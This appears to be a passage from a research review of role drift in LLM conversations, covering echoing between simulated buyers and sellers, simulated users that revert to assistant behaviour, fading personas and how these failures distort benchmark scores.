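No responder was best for every client. GPT-4o-mini was the safest partner for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus but the worst for another copy of itself. We therefore can't predict a pair's echoing rate by adding a score for how easily one model echoes to a score for how much echoing its partner provokes. That method would predict 64% for two copies of GPT-4o-mini, but the annotators found 82%.

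The annotators judged whole conversations and did not record which agent had echoed. Rates may be higher with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the responder partly because DeepSeek itself began speaking as the client. But Luo and Laban removed the echoing by changing the client's history, which suggests that the client was usually the agent that echoed.

The 82% can't be compared directly with Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate of around 70%, because the test setups differed. Luo and Laban's clients had no tools, no scoring scheme and nothing to buy. The Salesforce code also marks an agent's earlier messages as its own, while Luo and Laban deliberately left that adjustment out of their ordinary transcript. Their rates show what can happen when software gives a model a history that does not fit its point of view.

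The results limit what the Salesforce averages can predict. A company that knows its agent's average rate against three sellers still doesn't know the rate against the next seller.

### What echoing costs

Shekkizhar and colleagues write that echoing undermines an agent's objectives, and that a customer who echoes the seller can end up with a booking "at sub-optimal terms". But they don't compare the scores of conversations with and without echoing. They had most of what they needed for that comparison, since each agent had a scoring scheme and GPT-4o had judged every completed conversation. They report that the value of the outcome varied substantially within a single setup, but this could be true even if echoing had no effect.

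In one of their examples, the customer seems to have gained from echoing. GPT-4o, acting for a car dealer, offered a 2024 Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500, or $36,000 in all. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the customer but answered as the dealer, saying "I can include the backup camera for you" and naming a total of $35,000. GPT-4o called this a great deal and said it would start the paperwork.

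The customer had taken over the dealer's power to set the price and lowered it by $1,000. If the sale went through at that price, the dealer paid for the customer's mistake. A buyer who stayed in role could have asked for the same price. Perhaps GPT-4o would have haggled over a request but accepted what sounded like a dealer's final offer, though one conversation isn't enough to tell.

The hotel examples don't show a clear loss either. The researchers print three hotel conversations in enough detail to score, and the table scores them with the customer's printed scheme, assuming the same $150 budget for all three. Besides a point per dollar and three for late checkout, the scheme awards five points for Wi-Fi and three for breakfast.

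| Customer's model | When it echoed | Deal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Before the booking | $160 with Wi-Fi and late checkout | −2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | After the booking | $140 with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet-4 | Never | $175 with Wi-Fi and breakfast | −17 |

Claude Sonnet-4 got the worst deal under this scheme, even though Shekkizhar and colleagues present its conversation as an example of a model keeping its role. It told the hotel that $170 was pushing its budget, then accepted $175 with breakfast included. The three conversations involve different models and sellers, so they can't show that echoing is harmless, but they do show how little you can tell about the quality of a deal from the language of the conversation.

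The timing of an echo also matters. Gemini-2.5-Pro, acting for the customer, wrote "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" after it had accepted the room at $140 and the hotel had confirmed the reservation. The message would look absurd to a human reader, but it could not have made this booking more expensive because the price was already fixed. An echoing rate counts it the same as an echo during the bargaining.

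Other slips could cost far more than a few dollars a night. When o3 was supposed to be buying lithium-ion cells, it wrote a sales proposal instead, offering to fill a $320,000 order. If the supplier's model had accepted and the software had treated the exchange as binding, the buyer's company would have promised to deliver the goods it was trying to buy. A comparison of prices would miss this kind of loss. A study that leaves out failed deals would miss losses too, because a customer who ends the conversation without a room may have lost more than one who overpaid.

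Even a comparison of average scores would not show whether echoing lowers them, because conversations with echoing may also involve a weaker model or a harder bargain, either of which could lower the score. A better test would copy a conversation up to the customer's first message that slips out of role, and have the customer's model rewrite that message until it stays in role. Researchers could then run both versions to the end and compare the scores.

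No published study seems to have measured both role loss and the resulting deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) measures outcomes in negotiations by newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.1. It scores each model by its share of the surplus, the gap between the most that the buyer would pay and the least that the seller would accept. Twelve of the models did better as sellers than as buyers, partly because models walked away more often when selling. When a deal was possible, GLM 5.1 always reached one as the buyer but only 90.2% of the time as the seller. So a model may do worse as a buyer because it agrees too readily, even if it never loses its role.

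Echoing also makes simulated conversations less useful as data. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations between clients and responders, with 5,000 for each pairing. If they had used ordinary transcripts and the rates in their table had held, about 17,000 of those conversations would have contained echoing. A model trained on them would learn from clients who sometimes talk like their advisers. Luo and Laban warn that this would weaken later training and evaluation, but they did not train a model on such data to measure the effect.

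### Reports from working software

Software fault reports offer some evidence of how often role drift troubles people who build and use these systems, which experiments can't measure. Most of these reports describe other problems, though. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 open-source projects. They used a language model and then manual review to find the 944 that concerned several agents working together, and classed 36 of these (3.8%) as role issues.

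Of the 36, 30 are errors in assigning roles. In Rehman and colleagues' example, a CAMEL system could not proceed because it had not received good enough compatibility scores for the user's role. The other six are wrong labels in logs or chat histories. In AutoGen, another framework for running several agents, the software recorded messages from the user's agent as if the assistant had written them. This figure is therefore not a rate of role drift, even though the category's description mentions agents that fail to follow their intended roles.

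These are mostly bugs in the software around the model, but a wrong label could still lead to drift if the software later gives the faulty history to a model. Rehman and colleagues list one such case under communication problems, in which an incorrect role assignment led another agent to misinterpret the context.

The 3.8% is also a share of reported faults, so it doesn't measure how many conversations go wrong. Developers tend to report software that crashes, loops or stops early. An agent that talks as if it were the hotel but still completes the booking may go unreported, because its owner may never read the transcript.

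In February 2026, a software fault caused a model to lose its role completely. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the messaging service Discord. The software also regularly sent the agent automatic prompts to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these, the agent answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could message the user on Discord.

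The failure occurred because the software sent the description of Paul at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model then had the whole conversation but not the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated prompts had gradually weakened the persona, but the failure did not appear in any of 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

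When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure, such as treating Paul as a third party or not recognising the Discord channel. None of the 20 sessions where the software sent the persona every time showed any. The agent reverted to being the assistant, Claude, rather than echoing the user's role. This may not even count as drift, because the system prompt on those turns no longer mentioned Paul. The 37 out of 40 is therefore the failure rate under this bug, and doesn't measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 abandons a role that its prompt still assigns.

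The harm to the user is easier to see here than in the hotel bookings. The agent sometimes replied to a person with only the code it used to acknowledge an automatic prompt, and the software deleted messages that contained only that code. Fraile Navarro calculates that the software would have deleted 9 of the 37 failed replies, leaving the user with no answer.

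## Which tasks and assigned roles are lost most often?

A model may lose its role more often in one task than in another. In the Salesforce experiments, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing the customer, echoed in 58% of car purchases, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply-chain deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash had high rates in all three tasks, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had low ones. Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed least in the supply-chain task.

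### Three sales tasks

GPT-4o ran at only one setting, so each of its percentages probably comes from about 30 conversations. At that sample size, the 95% intervals are about 40% to 74% for cars, 13% to 43% for hotels and 8% to 34% for the supply chain. The gap between cars and the supply chain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of hotels and the supply chain could easily reverse in a second run.

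The judge was also less reliable on car sales. The table shows the results of the human check by task. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming people reviewed 30 conversations per task.

| Task | GPT-4o's echoing rate | Flagged conversations that reviewers confirmed | Passed conversations in which reviewers found echoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | 58% | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
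| Hotel booking | 25% | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Supply chain | 17% | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

If the judge made the same share of mistakes on GPT-4o's own conversations, the true rates would be about 46%, 27% and 21%. The difference between cars and the supply chain would shrink from 41 points to 25. This rough correction suggests that the judge's errors account for only part of the difference.

Shekkizhar and colleagues think the supply-chain rate is low because both agents in that task represent companies. A purchasing manager's writing is closer than a tourist's to the business style that models are trained to produce. They didn't test this, and the tasks also differ in their products and tools. A test could keep the same Toyota and dealer, and have the customer's model buy for a company fleet in half of the runs and for a family in the other half.

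### Patient and doctor

Echoing was rarer in the medical consultations. The rate was 2% for GPT-5, 15% to 18% for the Gemini-2.5 models and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge flagged no consultations for the other models, including GPT-4o, which averaged 33% across the three sales tasks.

Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to keep their assigned roles when one role clearly has more authority than the other. A doctor has professional standing and knows more medicine than the patient, so it should be more obvious what each of them ought to say than it is for a hotel guest and a receptionist, who have no such ranking.

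But drift may be harder for the judge to recognise in a medical consultation. In a sales conversation, a buyer who writes "our hotel" has clearly slipped into the seller's role. A patient and a doctor discuss the same body, readings and plan, so a model playing the patient can start to reason as the doctor and still write sentences that a patient might write. Human reviewers checked the judge only on sales conversations, so its error rate on medical ones is unknown.

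Neither explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate rose from 11.5% in sales to 30% in medicine. A protective hierarchy or a judge that misses more cases should have lowered the rate. If the sample sizes are what they appear to be, the model lost its role in about 9 of 30 consultations and 10 of 90 sales conversations, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the model recited textbook medicine when playing the patient, and the judge counted this as speaking for the doctor. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell whether the judge was right, since that depends on each message's wording.

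The consultations also involved no bargaining. The doctor was scored on thoroughness and patient satisfaction, and the patient on having concerns addressed and understanding the advice. The medical task therefore both introduced a hierarchy and removed the conflict over money, and either change could have lowered the rate. Testing a doctor and patient who have to negotiate the price of a scan would help separate the two effects.

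Asking for advice doesn't by itself keep a model in its role. Luo and Laban's clients were also seeking help, yet echoing was common in their conversations. The responder was told to chat as a peer, which fits the idea that hierarchy matters. But changing the transcript format removed the echoing without changing the participants' status.

### Customers and sellers

In all three sales tasks, customers accounted for more of the echoing than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to post-training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. During this training, the model nearly always provides the service and the human requests it. A model playing a hotel clerk can therefore do roughly what its training rewarded, while one playing a guest has to let the other side help, which it has practiced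 much less.

If this is right, the same model should lose the customer's role more often than the seller's. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) played both roles, so the experiments contain the data to test this fairly. But the published comparison of roles pools all the models and reports only the split for each task.

The pooled figures favour the sellers, but some of the difference between the roles may come from the models that filled them. The researchers describe their three sellers as high-performing models that rarely echo. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had the highest rate as a customer, never played a seller. Adding it as a fourth seller would have been informative and taken far fewer model calls than testing all 22 customer configurations in both roles, which would have required about two million calls instead of 250,000.

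The counting method may also exaggerate the asymmetry. The judge has examples of only the customer's failures, and it can name only one agent per conversation. If the customer starts talking like the hotel and the hotel later starts talking like a guest, only the customer's failure is counted.

The customers' rate may also be higher because their role was already partly an assistant's. In every version of the hotel customer's prompt, the model is booking a room "on behalf of a human", although the longest version contradicts this by also describing the room as "for yourself". A model working for an absent traveller could reasonably write "I've saved that offer for you" to the traveller, but sending that sentence to the hotel is a mistake. Some customers that seem to be copying a clerk may therefore be assistants addressing the wrong person. The hotel's model had no absent client, so it could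 not confuse one with its conversation partner.

The training explanation still seems likely to be at least partly right, because other researchers have tested one of its predictions. A role should be harder to keep the further it is from the assistant's role, and the user's role is the furthest.

### Models playing the user

Naous and colleagues tested this with the quiz described earlier, in which a simulated user asks a question and the assistant asks the user for the answer. In a second test, the user asks an open question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. The simulated user passes if it turns down the suggestion and sticks to its question. Each test used 2,000 openings.

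| Model playing the user | Did not answer its own quiz question | Stuck to its original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 78% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 89% |
| UserLM-1b | 91% | 94% |
| UserLM-8b | 94% | 95% |
| USP-8b | 98% | 98% |

The first four models are assistants prompted to act as a user. The last three had further training on messages that real people wrote to chatbots. Naous and colleagues trained the two UserLM models, and USP-8b comes from earlier work by another group. The prompted assistants reverted to the assistant's role in 20% to 61% of the quiz trials, compared with 2% to 9% for the user-trained models.

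GPT-4o, prompted to play a user, answered its own question in most trials. A weak prompt is unlikely to be the reason. Naous and colleagues had tried several prompts and chosen the one that best predicted real users' messages. It told the models to spread their request over several turns, keep it short and make the occasional typo.

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on both tests, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. The UserLM models improved slightly with size. These results support the view that training for the role matters more than general ability, at least on tests this narrow.

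The two tests measure different failures. A model playing the user has reverted to the assistant role if it answers its own question. If it instead gives up on the song and agrees to read about instruments, it is still playing a user, though an unusually agreeable one. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fairly good at avoiding reversion but poor at refusing the suggestion, so we can't infer a model's score on one test from its score on the other.

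### What audits of simulated users count

Companies and researchers often test assistants on simulated users, and some have checked how often the simulation goes wrong. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar et al., 2025) used simulated users with short personas to test business agents on sales and customer service. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) extended τ-bench, in which an agent must help a simulated customer while following company rules. *AURA* (2025) compared GPT-4o's messages as a τ-bench airline customer with the instructions it had received. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that can ask a user for help, checked whether a person would have replied similarly to the simulated user.

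| Audit | What the reviewers counted | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Conversations | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| *AURA*, airline tasks | Conversations | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Barres and colleagues, retail tasks | Simulator error rate | 40%, with 12% critical |
| Barres and colleagues, telecom tasks | Simulator error rate | 16%, with 6% critical |
| *AppWorld-UL* | Single replies | 4 of 312 (1.3%) |

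These percentages can't be ranked. One error in 20 conversations is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%. The rate for *AppWorld-UL* is low partly because it is measured per reply rather than per conversation. If 1.3% of replies were wrong and the errors were independent, about 6% of conversations with five replies would contain an error.

The audits don't count role reversals separately. The only error Huang and colleagues found was an irrelevant reply to a question the simulated user had misunderstood. *AURA* lists four kinds of error: being too proactive, contradicting the instructions, leaving out details and misinterpreting something. In *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, mentions simulated users who ended the conversation too early. A simulated customer who forgets to mention the colour of the shoes, or hangs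 up before the refund goes through, is unrealistic but still playing the customer.

Shekkizhar and colleagues cite both CRMArena-Pro and τ²-bench as earlier observations of role inconsistency, but the errors described above only weakly support that claim. The 40% figure for the retail tasks may include some role reversals, but neither it nor the 5% figure is a reversal rate.

The difference between retail and telecom suggests that giving simulated users tools could make them more reliable. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a mock phone it can operate. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer's model can check the phone instead of making up an answer. Barres and colleagues also limited the tools so that the customer still needed the agent's help. The error rate was less than half that of the retail tasks, where the user has only written instructions, though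 the tasks themselves also differed.

### Users who are too polite

A simulated user can stay in its role and still be a poor substitute for a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four tasks by chatting with a GPT-4o agent. GPT-4o also played the simulated users.

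The conversations were about equally long, but the simulated users were more polite. Words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% of people's turns. They also asked questions in 18.8% of turns, compared with 9.8% for people. None of this is role reversal, since a customer who often says "thank you" is still acting as a customer.

Jeong and colleagues found a related problem: newer models seldom predict that a user will give up. They asked models to predict, at each turn of 735 real eight-turn conversations, whether the user would leave. GPT-5.4 predicted a departure in 26% of the conversations and picked the correct turn in 3.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did better, with 59.4% and 10.7%. A model that rarely predicts departures will probably simulate patient users, though predicting that a user will leave isn't quite the same as leaving while playing one.

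### How this distorts an assistant's score

A simulated user that reverses roles can raise or lower an assistant's score. The assistant may get credit for work it didn't do if the user answers its own question, and a good assistant may fail if the user offers help and never states its request.

Serious simulator errors of any kind can also make equally hard tasks look unequal. Suppose an assistant would complete 70% of tasks in both retail and telecom if the simulated users made no errors. If every critical simulator error caused a failure, the error rates found by Barres and colleagues would reduce its score to about 62% in retail and 66% in telecom, a four-point difference caused by the simulator. *AURA* notes that some errors do no harm in practice.

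Simulated users that are too cooperative are more likely to make an assistant look good. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, varied how much information it gave at once and added its own requirements, such as naming a function "rabbit".

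Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. They may be right, but real people did not attempt the same tasks, so we don't know what the assistant would have scored with them. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the GPT-4o user. An assistant that is missing part of the problem will fail more often, so some of the 17-point drop may come from a small model leaving out information rather than from more realistic behavior.

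Seshadri and colleagues did have human results to compare with. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants and about 50% with simulated users, so the averages were close. To see whether they were close for the right reasons, the researchers grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%, and calculated an average gap:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

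Here *i* is the difficulty group and wᵢ is the share of human attempts in that group. The absolute value stops an overestimate in one group from cancelling an underestimate in another. The error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated users had been 60%.

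Part of the first gap is probably luck. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were not impossible. The agent would have done better on those tasks in a second set of simulated runs too. Luck is a poorer explanation for the second gap, because the agent averaged about 68% on the full set of retail tasks. Tasks that landed in the 60% group by chance should have moved towards that average, but the group fell to 39%.

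The error was also larger for American participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), at 20.3 points, than for those who spoke Standard American English (SAE), at 11.7 points. Telling the simulated users to limit polite words to one or two per conversation reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for SAE speakers.

Real users also make more mistakes than simulated ones, so politeness can't explain all of the difference between them. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with real users and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would spend too much time fixing the agent's execution and too little helping customers who had misunderstood something.

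The model that plays the simulated user can also change the result. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, *AppWorld-UL* found much less variation between simulators (a standard deviation of 2.2 points). Its simulated users mostly answer requests for help, which may leave less room for differences in manner.

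Developers also train assistants on simulated conversations, but this training may not help real users if the simulated user is unrealistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports an experiment in which two copies of a small assistant were trained identically except for the model that played the user. Judge models gave the copy trained with a role-playing model higher scores for its conversations with that simulated user, but in a study with 283 participants, people preferred it over the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a user-trained model over the original 58% of the time.

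A larger role-playing model didn't solve this. In a separate automated test, replacing a 14-billion-parameter role-playing model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original only from 61% to 63%, which is within the margin of error. With user-trained models, the same increase in size raised the win rate from 68% to 75%.

### Group discussions

Customers, patients and users all talk to a partner who has a different job. Some earlier work looked at roles that differ in background but not in job. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji and colleagues (2024) gave models national identities, had them discuss questions in groups, and compared what each agent said before, during and after the discussion.

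Some agents gave up their own opinions and adopted the group's. This is conformity, and an agent can conform without losing its role. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) later found that how much agents conform depends on the model, the size of the majority and how long they interact. Baltaji and colleagues also found that some agents ended up with opinions no agent had expressed.

Agents rarely changed identity outright. During debate, an agent presented itself as a different nationality in about one of every 2,000 interactions. The simple automatic check probably missed less explicit cases, and the rate counts single interactions rather than whole conversations. Even so, it is much lower than the rates for hotel guests and car buyers. This may be because all the agents in the group had the same job, so there was no other job to take over.

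When an agent changed nationality, it usually adopted one that the previous message had mentioned and that no other agent in the group had. For example, an agent playing a German might begin to speak as a Brazilian because another agent had just mentioned Brazil. Baltaji and colleagues concluded that the recent conversation influenced what the model wrote more than the role in its prompt did.

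## Do longer conversations make it worse, and does reasoning help?

In the Salesforce conversations, echoing usually began late. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the first out-of-role message came at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer than the rest, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7. They report that echoing becomes more likely as the turn number rises, and suspect that a model's instructions influence its output less as the conversation grows.

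| Model | Average turn of the first echo |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 | about 3 to 4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet-4 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.9 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are the exceptions, but they rarely echoed, so their averages come from few cases. If GPT-4.1 had about 90 sales conversations, its rates of 5% to 13% mean that roughly eight conversations had echoing. The judge wrongly flags around 5% of clean conversations, so about half of those eight could be false alarms. A false alarm can fall on an early message as easily as on a late one. The human reviewers checked the judge's verdict on each conversation but not which message it marked as the start of echoing, so the onset figures for every model depend on the judge alone.

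### Why the first slip comes late

A long conversation may contain more echoing simply because the model has more chances to slip. The risk in each turn may also rise as the conversation goes on. Or echoing may depend mainly on reaching the closing stage, where the model is confirming and thanking and can easily use its partner's phrases, however many turns came before.

We can work out what to expect if the model only has more chances. Let *p* be the risk of a slip in each turn and *n* the number of turns:

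chance of at least one slip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of echoing is a constant 4% per turn, the chance that it happens at least once is about 31% over 9 turns and 52% over 18, so length alone can raise the echoing rate.

But if the risk were the same at every turn, the first slip would come near the middle of the conversation on average. With a 4% risk and nine turns, the average would be turn 4.7, slightly before the middle because a first slip at turn 8 requires seven turns without one. With a higher risk, the first slip should come even sooner. Gemini-2.5-Flash would need a constant risk of about 11% to echo in 70% of ten-turn conversations, and its first slip would then come at turn 4.5 on average, but the observed average was turn 6.9.

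The researchers number both agents' messages in a single sequence, so the customer may have written only every second turn. That wouldn't remove the discrepancy, because a constant risk across turns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would still give an average of no more than 6.

However, a constant risk per turn can explain why conversations with echoing were longer, even if echoing doesn't prolong them. Suppose half of all conversations last 6 turns and half last 12, with a 4% risk in every turn. The longer ones would be more likely to include echoing, so conversations with echoing would average 9.8 turns and the others 8.6, close to the reported figures. But the first slip would still come at about turn 5 on average, so the late onset needs another explanation.

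The closing stage may well be what prompts echoing. In conversations with echoing, the first slip came on average two turns before the end, around when a customer accepts the offer and the seller confirms it. In the clearest case, the hotel's model wrote "You're all set, Mr. Smith!" and listed the booking details, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, as the customer, replied with the same greeting and much the same list. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed when the hotel asked whether to proceed with Room 103. Exceptions include o3's sales proposal for lithium-ion cells, which followed a message that the supplier had no details of the product.

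A rise in echoing with turn number could reflect the closing stage just as well as a gradual loss of the role, because late turns are also closing turns. To measure the risk at turn 8, researchers would need to divide the number of first slips at that turn by the number of conversations that had reached it without one. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report these per-turn rates. A more direct test would make the seller reject the first few offers to prolong the bargaining. Turn number would matter most if the first slip still came around turn 8, and the closing stage would matter most if the slip came later, along with the confirmation.

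### Fading and copying over many rounds

An older experiment had no closing stage, because its models had nothing to buy or confirm. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or respond with lots of joy. The researchers then returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the model answer again. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

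This method tests each round separately, so longer conversations don't have extra chances to fail. Averaged over 200 conversations, the model still followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on. This is better evidence that the risk per turn can rise than the Salesforce averages are.

Li and colleagues suggest a mechanism. When a model produces the next piece of text, it gives each earlier piece a weight, called attention. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a message but dropped from one message to the next. They caution that this shows only that the two declines occur together.

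The researchers also checked whether the model had begun to follow its partner's instruction, and found that it increasingly did. A model told to answer in French might start to sound joyful after several rounds with a joyful partner. The experiment therefore shows both that a model's assigned instruction fades and that the model picks up its partner's. The fading can happen on its own, since the researchers repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt and ruled out the partner's instructions as the cause. In most cases, the model also didn't take on a full role. The instructions mainly concerned language, format, facts and manner, so a model could become as cheerful as its partner without starting to do its partner's job.

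LLaMA2 is now several generations old, but newer models also influence each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models hold 20-turn debates on controversial topics, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each model debated a copy of itself in some runs and a different model in others. The researchers turned the final messages into vectors and compared the distances between them:

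contraction = 1 − (distance when the two models debate each other / distance when each debates itself)

Two models usually ended up more alike after debating each other, with the gap between them shrinking by an average of 23.6% across 17 pairs. The change ranged from a 68.0% reduction for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to a 1.3% increase for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku moved towards its partners less than any other model, while they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

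The debates also assigned each model a side, which is closer to a role than style is. After every turn, Ko and Geiping gave the model a questionnaire about the topic. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers whichever side they had, while Grok kept its position. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it.

The GPT opposers come closest to taking on the partner's role, since supporting the statement was the partner's job. But they may have been returning to their own opinion, because each model settled at its own characteristic level of support when the researchers assigned no sides. The questionnaire was also separate from the debate, so a model could support the statement there and still argue against it in its next message. The study is good evidence that partners affect style and opinion, but it doesn't measure how often a model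 speaks for the other side.

### Assigned characters that fade into the assistant

A character can also fade when the conversation contains no other role to copy. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The models answered a prepared list of user messages for more than 100 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In one version the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the other the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

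The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. Like Li and colleagues' method, this separates a change in the model from the number of chances it has had to fail. The models' style, consistency and knowledge of their characters all declined as the conversations went on. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave with no character.

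The wording of the answers changed in the same direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used software to find combinations of words that distinguish a model playing a character from the same model without one. By the last round, the software found 41.27% fewer of these combinations. After being interviewed as Lestat for 102 rounds, one of Google's Gemma models answered a question about drugs with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". That answer is an example of reversion to the assistant rather than echoing. The user in these conversations only asked questions, and the models drifted towards their default way of answering.

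The subject of the conversation mattered as well as its length. Models lost their characters faster when the user asked for help than when the user interviewed them, even after controlling for the amount of text. This makes sense because an interview keeps prompting a model playing a vampire to talk about being one, while the model can help with shortbread without mentioning vampires. A model acting as a customer's agent may lose its role for a similar reason, since little in a conversation about room numbers and checkout times reminds it that it is the guest.

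Larger models kept their assigned characters better, although even the largest partly lost them. Choi and colleagues found that, without a persona, larger models changed more, so keeping an assigned character and staying the same without one seem to be different abilities.

### Long work sessions

Models with no assigned character can change during a long session too. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied three real work sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest of which ran to 9,643 turns. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so the question never affected the original session. They did this with 23 models and, for comparison, asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

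A judge model scored each answer from 0, for an unhedged personal claim, to 3, for the disclaimers typical of an assistant. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, said after filler that it had no favourite programming language, but well into the coding session it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". The gap on coding questions was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models.

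Answers to questions about the model's identity changed much less. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 for questions about coding and 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?", but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" and "Are you a person?". The models, which had not been assigned a persona, lost some of the default assistant's reserve but did not take on another identity.

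Ding and colleagues also measured when the gap first appeared in four Claude models.

| Turn | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Most of these values are uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction for the three models that drifted, and by less for Opus 4.1. Even so, the drift doesn't look like a slow build-up. Sonnet 4.5 had changed after a single turn, Haiku 4.5 by turn 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by turn 25, while Opus 4.1 never clearly changed. Length can't explain the gap at turn 1, when there was hardly any conversation. The comparison with filler is also designed to cancel out the effect of length, so the gap must come from the session's content.

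The next thousand turns may still make a difference. The paper says that about 30,000 characters of text were placed before a question, which is too little to hold thousands of turns, so a model questioned at turn 1,500 probably saw only part of the session. Two judge models also agreed only moderately on the scores (kappa 0.42), although 93.7% of their scores were within one point of each other.

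### What a resumed session can lose

Long-running agents face another risk from the way software stores a conversation. The agent called Paul failed because its software left out the persona when resuming a session. Fraile Navarro recorded the requests and found that the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn.

The number of earlier exchanges hardly mattered in Fraile Navarro's experiments. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 automatic checks before a person greeted the agent. When the software left out the persona, the agent failed in all 10 sessions at each of 1, 3 and 15 checks, and in 7 of 10 sessions at 7 checks. A gradual loss of the role would have produced more failures after 15 checks than after one.

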